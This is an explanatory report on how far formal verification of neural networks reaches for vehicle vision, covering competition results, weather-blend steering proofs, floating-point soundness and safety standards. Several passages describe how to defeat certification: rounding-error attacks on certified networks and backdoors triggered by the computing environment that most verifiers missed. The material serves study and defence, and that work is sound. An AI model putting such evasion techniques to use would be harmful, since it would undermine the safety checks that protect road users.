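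In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how well the assumption holds. They model the perception errors from one environment and calculate the system's minimum chance of staying safe under that model. They then collect data in a new environment and estimate the probability that the errors there fit the model. The result is a nested guarantee, such as 90% confidence that the system is safe at least 95% of the time. This method can reveal that a camera performs differently in a new city, but it can't account for a sticker that an attacker puts up after the engineers finish collecting data.

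## How close do proofs come to the vision networks in vehicles?

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is the best public record of what verifiers can handle. Its largest image network has 138 million parameters, which can make verifiers seem closer to proving properties of vehicle vision networks than they are.

### How the competition works

Each task, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, and each tool gets about six hours per benchmark. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it.

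*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 instances on 553 networks. α,β-CROWN won again, and Vibecheck came second. Vibecheck's developers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, write it over two months. Good verifiers have apparently become much easier to build, but the image benchmarks have not grown. The four in the table below had the same number of instances in 2026 as in 2025.

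### What the winner solved

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results from 2025, as Kaulen and colleagues report them:

| Network | Parameters | Image size | Property | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | Same label after small changes to all pixels | 0 | 43 | 95.6% of 45 |
| Reduced YOLO detector | unclear (listed as 22,000 to 37 million) | 52 × 52 | At least one box still finds the object | 61 | 0 | 84.7% of 72 |
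| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 32 × 32 | Same label at a budget of 1/255 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% of 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 224 × 224 | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 17 | 1 | 100% of 18 |

α,β-CROWN solved 43 of the 45 instances in the traffic-sign benchmark, each time by finding an input that broke the property. It never proved that the property held. The benchmark uses three images for each of three networks and combines each image with five budgets, from 1 to 15, presumably in grey levels out of 255. Nine instances therefore use the smallest budget, and since only two instances remained open, at least seven of those nine have a counterexample. The most accurate of the networks recognises 96.45% of clean German signs.

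YOLO is a family of object detectors. The benchmark's designers replaced the main part of an early version with a much smaller network. Kaulen and colleagues list it as having 22,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs. Neither range can describe a single network for 52 × 52 pictures, and the entry seems to repeat most of another benchmark's figures. The benchmark's property rules out a perturbation that hides the object completely, but allows one that makes the detector report an object that isn't there.

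Another tool, NNV, reported 71 proofs on the YOLO benchmark, ten more than α,β-CROWN. One of NNV's methods, based on conformal prediction, gives only probabilistic guarantees, and Kaulen and colleagues do not specify where NNV used it. NNV's results on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, are a reason for caution. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so their results must conflict on at least 19 instances.

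Other tools also reported incorrect proofs. One benchmark consists of 50 false properties with well-hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as proved, and CORA reported 18.

The 62.5% result for the vision transformers covers only cases of intermediate difficulty, so it is not a certified accuracy either. The designers left out images for which they had found an adversarial example and images that a simple method could verify. They had already made the networks easier to verify by limiting them to two or three layers. Both networks classify only about 60% of clean images correctly.

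### Why parameter counts mislead

α,β-CROWN solved every instance for VGG16 but failed on more than a third of those for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The number of parameters affects how long each step of a calculation takes. The number of steps depends more on how many inputs can vary and how many ReLUs this leaves undecided.

In the six-weight network, suppose both inputs can change by up to 0.4 from (1, 0.5). Then x1 − x2 lies between −0.3 and 1.3, so the second ReLU could be on or off. If only x1 can change, x1 − x2 lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and both ReLUs stay on. The network is then linear over the whole range and y is exactly 1, so a proof needs no splitting or approximation, even though the weights are the same.

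In VGG16, the first layer applies 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels. Changing one pixel can therefore affect at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million units. The change spreads in later layers, but the verifier starts with nearly every first-layer unit fixed. Some of the VGG16 properties allow every pixel to change. Kaulen and colleagues don't give the budgets for these, and a very small budget would also leave few ReLUs undecided.

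Another benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five of the seven tools solved all 32 instances. The opposite happens with Relusplitter, a program that makes a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. It does this by turning decided ReLUs into undecided ones. One way to do so uses the identity

z = ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t

If z always lies between 1 and 3, a ReLU applied to it is always on. With t = 2, the right-hand side gives the same number but contains two ReLUs that could each be on or off. On a set combining the original instances with those made using Relusplitter, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% and PyRAT, the third-placed tool, solved 35%.

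Transformers are hard to verify for a different reason. Even if the state of every ReLU is known, the verifier still has to approximate the products in the attention layers.

### Networks that drive

A benchmark named after the company Collins Aerospace comes closest to the size of a camera image, with about 1.2 million inputs and 1.8 million parameters. Two tools solved all six of its instances by finding a counterexample to each.

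Driving networks are far larger. Alpamayo 1, a driving model that NVIDIA announced in January 2026, has 10 billion parameters, about 130,000 times as many as the larger of the competition's vision transformers. It is built on a vision-language transformer and takes video as input. DriveLM, which Burbano and colleagues attacked, uses six cameras.

If each of six cameras takes pictures of 1280 × 720 pixels, the network receives about 16.6 million colour values at a time, roughly 2,000 times as many as the reduced YOLO detector receives. With four successive pictures from each camera, the number rises to 66 million. A certificate for one picture also doesn't cover such a network, because an attacker's sticker changes every picture in which it appears.

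It might still be possible to verify a large driving network for a property that lets only a few inputs vary. But someone has to find such a property, and it has to describe something that happens on roads.

### No definition of a pedestrian in pixels

A pedestrian detector should report a pedestrian whenever the picture contains one. A verifier can't use this requirement, because nobody can write down which arrays of pixel values show a pedestrian.

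Robustness properties avoid the problem by starting from one photograph that a person has labelled. This works for small changes because a person would give the altered photographs the same label.

Certificates that let every brightness value in a picture change by up to a fixed amount can't cover large changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a uniformly grey picture with every value at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible photograph. A network with certificates of that size for both a photograph of a pedestrian and one of an empty road would have to give the grey picture both labels, which no network can do, however well trained. But nightfall can easily darken a sunlit patch of road by more than 0.5.

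A budget too small to cover changes in weather is often too small to cover a change of viewpoint. When a camera moves slightly, a sharp edge between black and white may shift by one pixel, and the pixels along it switch from black to white or from white to black. A parked van that hides a pedestrian's legs changes a whole block of pixels just as much.

The underlying problem is that a budget lets each pixel change independently. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) points out that a budget large enough to allow a night-time picture also allows pictures no camera could take. A network might fail only on those, and the verifier would then report a danger that doesn't exist.

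Researchers have tried to solve this by describing a smaller set of more realistic pictures, or by stating the requirement in terms of something other than pixels.

### Proofs about generated scenes

One way to describe realistic pictures is with a generator, a second network that turns a few numbers into a picture. The verifier treats the generator and the vision network as one long network, whose input is a range of values for those few numbers instead of for thousands of pixels.

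One VNN-COMP benchmark uses a generator network that draws a vehicle ahead of the car. Its inputs are the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, which is 32 or 64 pixels a side. The property to prove is that this estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and in 2025 three tools solved all 21 instances, proving the property in nine and finding counterexamples in twelve.

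Such a counterexample is hard to interpret, because the second network may have estimated the distance wrongly or the generator may have drawn the vehicle in the wrong place.

Another benchmark applies the idea to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers for other changes in the scene. The property requires the steering command to stay close to that of a simpler model, which engineers could then use to analyse the aircraft's movement. Most tools solved all 60 instances, proving the property in 59 and finding a counterexample in one.

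Until recently, such properties were awkward to write down because the competition's file format could not relate a network's output to its input. The designers of the taxiway benchmark worked around this by adding a connection that copied the input into the output. Ladner and colleagues describe a new version of the format that allows properties involving several networks.

A proof of this kind covers only the pictures the generator can produce within the chosen range. If the generator was trained on photographs without cyclists at night, the proof doesn't cover them. Engineers have to test whether the generator is realistic and complete, so the uncertainty moves from the vision network to the generator. The generator is also unlikely to have learned to produce pictures that include an attacker's sticker.

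### Camera movement and weather as a single number

A simpler approach is to vary one physical quantity, as the MetaRoom benchmark does with a camera that moves forward or turns slightly in an indoor scene. Its networks have up to 7.4 million parameters. For 100 instances, α,β-CROWN produced 94 proofs and 5 counterexamples.

However, the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A car at 30 mph travels a hundredth of a millimetre in less than a millionth of a second. The benchmark also gives the verifier a separate range for each pixel instead of the movement itself, so the set again includes pictures that no camera position produces.

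Ghalan and colleagues kept the single quantity all the way through the proof. They worked in the driving simulator CARLA, where they could photograph the same view in clear weather and then again in fog, at night or in low sun. Any strength s between 0 and 1 gives a blend of the two pictures:

picture at strength s = clear picture + s × (disturbed picture − clear picture)

Thousands of pixels change, but the verifier has only one unknown, s. The researchers divided the range of s into 16 pieces and used CROWN to bound the steering command over each piece. These bounds were tight enough that a more elaborate version of CROWN barely improved them.

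### Four steering networks

The researchers trained two networks for a highway and two for a main road with tighter corners. For each road, one network was trained only on clear weather and the other on all four conditions. For each road, they first trained a larger network with about 107,000 ReLUs and then trained the smaller ones to imitate it. The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs, in three convolutional and two fully connected layers. Deeper networks with the same number of ReLUs had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide.

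The simulated car was a Tesla Model 3 with one front camera. It drove at a constant 20 mph, and the network controlled only the steering. The lane was 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so the car could drift 66.8 centimetres from the centre before part of it left the lane.

To turn this distance into a limit on steering, the researchers used a simple model of a car. A constant steering error makes the heading error grow steadily, so the sideways drift grows with the square of time:

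drift = speed² × time² × steering error / (2 × wheelbase)

The researchers assumed that an error lasts 1.85 seconds before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. For a car with a wheelbase of about three metres, the largest tolerable error is then 0.84 degrees. They chose 1.85 seconds to match the highway tests, then used the same value for the other road.

The verifier calculated how far each disturbance could move the steering away from its value in clear weather, at regular points along the route. A network received a certificate if the average of these deviations stayed within 0.84 degrees, even when the strength could differ from point to point. The table compares the certificates with simulated drives at full strength. Distances are the largest drift from the centre of the lane:

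| Network | ReLUs | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained in clear weather | 5,152 | 40 cm, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Highway, trained in all conditions | 15,456 | 11 cm, certified | 26 cm, certified | 16 cm, certified |
| Main road, trained in clear weather | 50,944 | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
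| Main road, trained in all conditions | 101,888 | 59 cm, not certified | 30 cm, not certified | 67 cm, certified |

The certificate agreed with the drive in ten of the twelve cases. In the other two, the network stayed in its lane but received no certificate. The researchers found particular combinations of strengths that pushed the average past the limit, so loose bounds were not the reason. Those combinations vary the strength from point to point in the most harmful way, while each simulated drive used the same strength throughout.

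The proofs took a few minutes per case on a graphics processor. Ghalan and colleagues emphasise that trying ten strengths at each of the main road's 133 points would give 10^133 combinations, but this overstates how hard the sampling would be. The average deviation is largest when the deviation at every point is largest, so running the network 1,330 times on the stored pictures, once for each strength at each point, would find the worst combination. The proof adds a guarantee for the strengths between those ten.

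### What the steering certificates cover

In the calculations, a verifier that checked only full strength would have certified two cases that exceeded the limit at intermediate strengths. For the main-road network trained in clear weather, the average deviation in low sun was 0.37 times the limit at full strength but 1.87 times the limit at a strength of 0.60. In fog, it was 0.69 times the limit at full strength but 1.01 times the limit at a strength of 0.41.

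Ghalan and colleagues use this weakness to explain why the car left its lane in both conditions. But the car left its lane at full strength, where the average was within the limit. The weakness appeared at a strength nobody tested in a drive, so it can't by itself explain why the car left its lane. The researchers leave drives at intermediate strengths to future work.

An average can hide dangerous errors. If the steering is off by ten times the limit at seven neighbouring points out of 133 and perfect everywhere else, the average error is only 0.53 times the limit, so the network could receive a certificate. But the seven points cover about 100 metres of road, and the car would leave its lane within the first second. A test based on the worst single picture would catch this, but the researchers tried one and found it rejected networks that drove well.

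Their results also show that the average is only loosely related to lane keeping. The main-road network trained in all conditions received a certificate for low sun, where it drifted the full 67 centimetres. It received none for night, where it drifted only 30 centimetres, less than its 40 centimetres in clear weather. The mathematical guarantee therefore applies to average steering on a recorded set of pictures, and any conclusion that the car will drive safely depends on the simulations.

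A blend also differs somewhat from thinner fog. Suppose full fog lets through 50% of the light from a nearby kerb and 10% from a distant car. In a standard model of uniform fog, halving the density raises these figures to about 71% and 32%. No single blending strength reproduces both, because the kerb needs a strength of about 0.59 and the car about 0.76.

Whether this affects the network is uncertain. Images of fog generated from that model looked reasonably like the fog in the CARLA simulator, but the network reacted far more strongly to them than to CARLA's own images, so similar-looking images can evidently produce different steering.

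The work took place entirely in simulation, and the method would be hard to use outside it. The method needs two pictures from exactly the same position that differ only in the condition being studied, and a real car can't produce such a pair by driving the road twice. The team gave up on a collection of real photographs for this reason. It also left out rain, because CARLA's rain changes randomly from one picture to the next.

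The networks on the main road may not have been typical either. The researchers trained 16 more networks on all four conditions, and none passed a stricter driving test.

### Proving only the last layers

Another option is to leave most of the network out of the proof. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, using a network developed by Audi that turns camera images into the next point and direction for a car to follow. Such networks can have millions of units, so the researchers cut theirs near the end and verified only the last layers:

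command = last layers(activations at the cut)

They wanted to prove statements such as "when the road bends right, the network never outputs a command to go far left". They trained a small extra network to recognise a right-hand bend from the activations at the cut, so that they could express this condition without referring to pixels. The verifier could then look for activations that the extra network classifies as a right-hand bend but that lead to a command to go far left.

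The verifier also needs the set of possible activations. Calculating that set from the pixels would mean verifying the large first part of the network after all, so the researchers instead used the ranges observed in the training data. The car would then need a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the activations leave those ranges.

This approach can handle a much larger network than those in the steering study, but it proves less. Ghalan and colleagues covered every step from the picture to the steering command. The proof about the Audi network depends on the monitor and on an extra network that sometimes fails to recognise a bend. Engineers can only estimate how often it fails, by testing it.

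An attacker could also attack the part the proof leaves out. Sabour and colleagues showed that a small change to one picture can make its activations resemble those of another. If someone did this to a picture of a left-hand bend, the activations at the cut could look like those of an ordinary right-hand bend. The monitor would raise no alarm, the extra network would report a right-hand bend, and the last layers would steer right, as the proof requires.

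## Does a proof about the model hold for the network in the car?

Even a proof that covers every layer usually describes a network that computes with exact real numbers. A vehicle's computer rounds after almost every step, may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and may store the weights in a lower-precision format than the one the verifier used. The resulting errors are usually tiny, but a certificate must hold for every input it covers, and an attacker can search for an input where these errors make it fail.

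### Rounding and the order of additions

The 32-bit floating-point format, known as single precision, keeps 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2^24, which is 16,777,216, it has room only for even numbers, so the computer rounds 16,777,217 back down to 16,777,216. Double precision keeps 53 digits and stores the number exactly. The same sum therefore has two answers:

2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 0 in single precision
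2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 1 in double precision

Changing the order also changes the result. In single precision, 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1, because the large numbers cancel before the computer adds the small one.

The order of additions can change the result even with ordinary numbers. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If a network answered "stop sign" for any total above 0.6, it would give that answer with the first order but not the second.

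A hidden unit may have to add thousands of products. A graphics processor splits the sum into parts, works on them at the same time and then combines them. The order of the additions can affect the result, and it can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of images processed at once. *TAO* (2025) lists other causes of varying results, including software that merges several operations into one.

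Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that some chips also use shorter number formats. Google's 16-bit BFloat16, for example, has only 128 values from 1 up to 2, while single precision has about 8.4 million. If a car's computer rounds the weights to such a format, it runs a different network from the one the verifier checked.

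### Attacking a certified network through rounding

Researchers had occasionally noticed wrong results from verifiers, but Jia and Rinard appear to have been the first to produce them systematically, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They trained two small networks, one on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10, and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming.

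Researchers darkened each test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then found a permitted change that left the correct class with barely the highest score, and made tiny random adjustments to the pixels until rounding errors changed the network's answer. The final image was still within the range of changes that MIPVerify had certified as safe.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images with each of five standard ways of computing a convolution, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd method is faster than the other four but has larger rounding errors, and they succeeded in 32 of its 64 cases.

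The attack needs images that the verifier can only just certify. CROWN, which has looser bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, which happened to block the attack. The looser bounds did not prevent an attack when the attacker could also choose the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network that CROWN wrongly certified, and found adversarial inputs for all five ways of computing it.

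An engineer might verify a budget of 0.1, claim only 0.09999 and hope that the difference covers the rounding error. Jia and Rinard reject this because nothing guarantees that the difference is large enough, particularly if an attacker designed the network to amplify rounding errors.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output that exact arithmetic would give. It is practically sound if they contain every output the network can produce on the computer that runs it.

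Many verifiers achieve the first kind by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, but this doesn't ensure the second. Suppose a verifier calculates 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 in single precision, working from left to right. It never has to round, so it reports that the result is exactly 1. A computer that adds the 1 before subtracting 2^24 outputs 0, because 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24.

Szász and colleagues proved that such cases exist for every standard floating-point format and rounding mode, provided the computer may add in any order. The problem affects interval propagation. It also affects the more elaborate methods they examined, including CROWN, because for a plain sum those methods do much the same calculation.

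A verifier could get a valid lower limit by adding the numbers in whichever order gives the smallest result, but no simple rule finds that order. Sorting them from largest to smallest sometimes fails, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. Verification is easier if the car's computer always adds in the same known order, since interval propagation in that order, with the same precision and rounding, is practically sound.

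They also tested whether an attacker could exploit the gap. They gave a digit-recognition network backdoors that respond to the computing environment, whereas an ordinary backdoor responds to something in the image. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly while the backdoor was dormant and 0.11% while it was active.

Two versions responded to precision and three to the order of additions. The researchers ran the last three in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, an ordinary or a graphics processor, and batches of one or ten images. They then tested the networks with eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, whose method is part of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. A configuration counted as catching a backdoor only if it did not certify any of 100 test images.

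| What the backdoor responds to | Where it was active | Configurations that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | one of two precisions | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest to catch | 5 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the third row to luck, because nothing in those verifiers guarantees success. The last row is weaker evidence of danger, because that backdoor never activated in any environment they tried. In the precision test, each verifier was tested on a network that misbehaved at a different precision from the one the verifier used, so the test doesn't show what would happen if engineers verified at the car's precision.

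With the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, one network was almost always wrong when it received images one at a time but performed normally when it received them in batches of ten. A manufacturer that tests in batches could therefore approve a network that fails in a car, where the software may process each image as it arrives.

### Networks that nobody has tampered with

For an honestly trained network, rounding seems to matter much less. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined a certifier that uses the network's Lipschitz constant. Rounding or programming errors in the certifier were unlikely to cause false certificates, because it computes with exact fractions and Murray and two colleagues had already formally verified its code.

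Murray still found false certificates for three image networks, but only for budgets between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the normal budgets, from 0.141 to 0.3 in Euclidean length, he searched for ordinary 8-bit images that would contradict a certificate and found none.

He then altered the weights to make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued. The certifier could not distinguish an altered network from the original because the two behave almost identically in exact arithmetic.

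Rounding is therefore a smaller risk for a carmaker that trains its own network than for one that buys a network from a supplier and relies on a certificate of its safety.

### When the verifiers disagree

The problem also arose without an attacker in the 2025 verification competition. Some inputs broke a property on one machine but not on another, which Kaulen and colleagues say had not come up in earlier competitions. The organisers therefore scored the tools twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that allowing the tolerance only swapped fifth and sixth place.

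The number of wrong answers changed far more. The table counts them for the main track, including claimed counterexamples that were missing or invalid. The 2026 figures come from Ladner and colleagues and a different set of tasks:

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, small tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
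| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

SobolBox's figures are unsurprising, since its developer describes its claims that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound". The counts for NeuralSAT and CORA rose by 12 and 18, the same as the numbers of deliberately false properties that they had reported as proved. The stricter rule had probably rejected the counterexamples to those properties, so wrong proofs were counted as correct.

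In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to stay exactly within the permitted inputs and checked the outputs with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output missed by up to 0.0001 still earned points but could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that using one fixed version makes the scoring repeatable but can't settle borderline cases independently of the software. The tool Agate gave 955 wrong answers that year, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

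### Making the arithmetic exact

Integers avoid this problem because adding them in any order gives the same result, as long as the total fits in the integer that stores it. If weights and activations are 8-bit integers, each product is at most 16,384 in size. A sum of 1,000 products is at most about 16 million, well below the limit of about 2.1 billion for a 32-bit integer. The verifier and the car can therefore get identical sums.

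Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions as integers with a fixed scale, as a route to practically sound verification. Converting and rescaling numbers still introduces rounding error, but engineers can bound it. The verifier also has to check the converted network rather than the original, and the car has to rescale numbers between layers by the same rules the verifier uses.

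Exact arithmetic doesn't make a network robust, however. Nearly all the parameters in the competition's traffic-sign networks are 1 or −1, yet α,β-CROWN disproved almost every robustness property.

Engineers can also keep floating-point numbers and force the computer to add them in a fixed order. Some software libraries do this, but *TAO* warns that it slows computation considerably and takes considerable engineering effort. A new chip or library version could also change the order, and the manufacturer would then have to verify the network again.

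### Allowing for rounding in the bound

A verifier doesn't need to know the order of additions if it allows for the worst one. For a sum of n numbers in single precision, a textbook limit that holds for every order is approximately

rounding error ≤ (n − 1) × 2^−24 × (sum of the numbers' absolute values)

For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, this allows an error of about 4, which is more than the difference between 0 and 1. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 10, it allows an error of only about 0.0006. Later layers can enlarge the error, as they enlarge an attacker's perturbation, so the verifier has to track the error through the whole network.

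Murray built a certifier on this principle. It issues a certificate only if

lead of the top score > L × ε + allowance for rounding

where L limits how quickly the lead can change. The check takes milliseconds per image and rejected every certificate that his searches had shown to be false. It cost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's real rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the loss. ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of five image networks when set to single precision.

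Murray's certifier handles only fully connected networks, so it can't yet certify the convolutional networks common in vehicle vision. A computer checked the mathematical theory, but nobody has formally verified the certifier's code. The guarantee also depends on how the car does the arithmetic. Jia and Rinard point out that switching to the Winograd method or to BFloat16 would invalidate such a bound or require a new analysis. PyRAT finished third in 2026, and its developers claim it accounts for rounding only when it runs on an ordinary processor.

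### Verifying the program itself

Engineers can verify the code that the car will run, instead of modelling the rounding. Manino and colleagues show why this can matter with SoftSign, an activation function that computes x / (|x| + 1). On paper, a larger x never gives a smaller result. But in single precision, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994, which a verifier would miss if it checked only the formula.

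Researchers tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C, with known correct answers. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11%, a wrong one for 3%, and no verdict for the rest. The verifiers couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. The largest network tested had 170,000 parameters, less than a fifth as many as the smallest of the competition's traffic-sign networks. Giving the verifiers code for the mathematical functions they lacked barely helped.

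Most of the tools improved sharply between 2023 and 2024, after the same group released an earlier version of this test, so the results may be poor partly because developers had not focused much on neural networks. But software verifiers have to track every rounding step as well as every ReLU, and they would have to improve enormously to handle a network that drives a car.

### Checking the proof

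Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. But when a verifier reports that a property holds, the competition's organisers have no comparable test and usually discover a mistake only if another tool finds a counterexample. They hope to eventually require each tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check. NeuralSAT's developers are among those working on producing such proofs.

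This would catch bugs in the verifier, because the checking program can be much simpler than the program that searched for the proof. It would not by itself catch rounding errors in the car. The certifier that Murray examined had formally verified code and used exact arithmetic, but it still issued false certificates because its proof described a network that doesn't round. The checked proof would have to specify which number format, rounding rules and orders of addition it covers, and the car's computer would have to follow them.

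## What do vehicle safety rules accept in place of a proof?

Under the main vehicle safety standards and laws, a manufacturer has to look for hazards systematically, reduce them, test the vehicle and watch for problems after selling it. None of these rules appears to require a mathematical proof of a network's robustness. The manufacturer's steps can produce good evidence about ordinary errors, but much less about deliberate attacks.

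### Five standards for one network

Industry experts write these standards, and following them is usually voluntary, although authorities often treat them as a benchmark for good engineering. Five matter most for a network that reads road signs:

| Standard | Subject | What engineers have to do for a perception network |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | Rate each hazard and develop the system with matching rigour |
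| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault | Find conditions in which a working network performs badly, and reduce the risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | Set safety requirements for the model and its data, and collect evidence that it meets them |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity | Identify possible attacks, rate their risk and decide how to treat it |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles as a whole | Write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe |

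The cause of an error determines which standard applies. If a car misses a stop sign because a bit flipped in memory, that is a fault under ISO 26262. If the car misses it because low sun blinded the camera, nothing is broken and ISO 21448 applies. If someone has put tape on the sign, ISO/SAE 21434 applies.

Pavlitska and colleagues checked which of their five limitations of neural networks each standard addresses. ISO 26262 addresses none of them, and UL 4600 addresses all five, including weakness to adversarial attacks. The researchers consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guide to the risks of machine learning. It recommends robustness testing, backup systems and training on altered copies of images.

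### Where ISO 26262 expects code

The software part of ISO 26262 assumes that each safety requirement can be traced to a unit of source code that somebody can review and test. Aravantinos and Diehl found that this link is broken in trained networks.

The standard also calls for measuring how much of the code the tests have run, but this too is a poor check on a neural network, because a few tests can run all of its code. A program for the six-weight network needs one "if" for ReLU and another for the threshold of 0.75. The input (1, 1) runs both branches of the first "if", because one hidden unit is above zero and the other is not. Adding the input (1, 0), which gets the answer "no stop sign", covers both branches of the second. Two tests therefore give full branch coverage. A couple of images could do the same for a network with a hundred million weights, because it mostly runs the same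 few lines of code more often.

ISO 26262 remains useful for the parts of the system that store and run the weights, such as the processor, the memory and the program that does the arithmetic, but it gives engineers no way to show that the weights are right.

### A misread stop sign, analysed twice

The method that Pavlitska and colleagues proposed in 2026 runs two existing procedures side by side. ISO 26262 supplies the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), and ISO/SAE 21434 supplies the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The table applies their steps to a driverless car that misreads a stop sign. The security ratings follow their own for a sticker attack, and the safety ratings are an illustration:

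| Step | Safety analysis (HARA) | Security analysis (TARA) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the system | Network that reads signs in camera images and reports them to the planning software | The same |
| 2. Describe its function and what needs protection | Report every stop sign that applies to the car | Integrity of the reported signs |
| 3. Identify what could happen | The car enters a junction without stopping and another vehicle hits it | Someone tapes over part of the sign and the network reports a speed limit |
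| 4. Rate it | Severity 3 of 3 (possible deaths), exposure 4 of 4 (stop signs on most drives), controllability 3 of 3 (no driver to intervene) | Impact high, feasibility medium (the attacker has to reach the sign) |
| 5. Classify it | ASIL D | High risk |
| 6. Respond | Safety goal: the car stops wherever a stop sign requires it | Reduce the risk with robust training and attack detection |

ASIL stands for Automotive Safety Integrity Level and runs from A to D, with D the strictest. Ratings that add up to 10 give ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If an attentive driver could usually brake in time, controllability would be rated 2 and the hazard would be ASIL C.

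Exposure in this scheme means how often the car meets a stop sign, not how often the network misreads one or anyone tampers with one. The hazard therefore stays at ASIL D even if no attacks are known, whereas the security rating depends on how feasible an attack is. In Wang and colleagues' tests, stickers hid a stop sign in only 2 of 12 combinations. The maker of a car that resisted all the stickers could argue for a lower feasibility rating, at least until someone published a more effective attack.

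Engineers who work through both columns can see that one weakness needs two kinds of attention, which separate teams might miss. But they still can't tell when they have done enough, because neither column has a pass mark for "robust training".

### United Nations rules

Two international agreements govern most vehicle rules. Countries that belong to the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. Members of the 1998 agreement, including the United States, develop common technical rules that each must then turn into national law.

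*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers vehicle cybersecurity. To get approval, a manufacturer needs a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment of the vehicle. The regulation's list of threats mainly concerns servers, communication channels, software updates and data inside the car. A sticker on a road sign fits poorly into these categories, but manufacturers also have to consider other relevant risks. They have to test whether their security measures work, which is a much weaker requirement than proving something about a neural network.

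On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and credible test environments, and must monitor their vehicles in use. The vehicles must drive at least as safely as a competent human. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, Japan's co-chair said the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A robustness certificate would be one of these pass/fail criteria.

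The rules come in two versions, one for each agreement. The version for the 1958 agreement, Regulation 185, can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because a legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives that agreement's members six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected both versions to enter into force within about a month.

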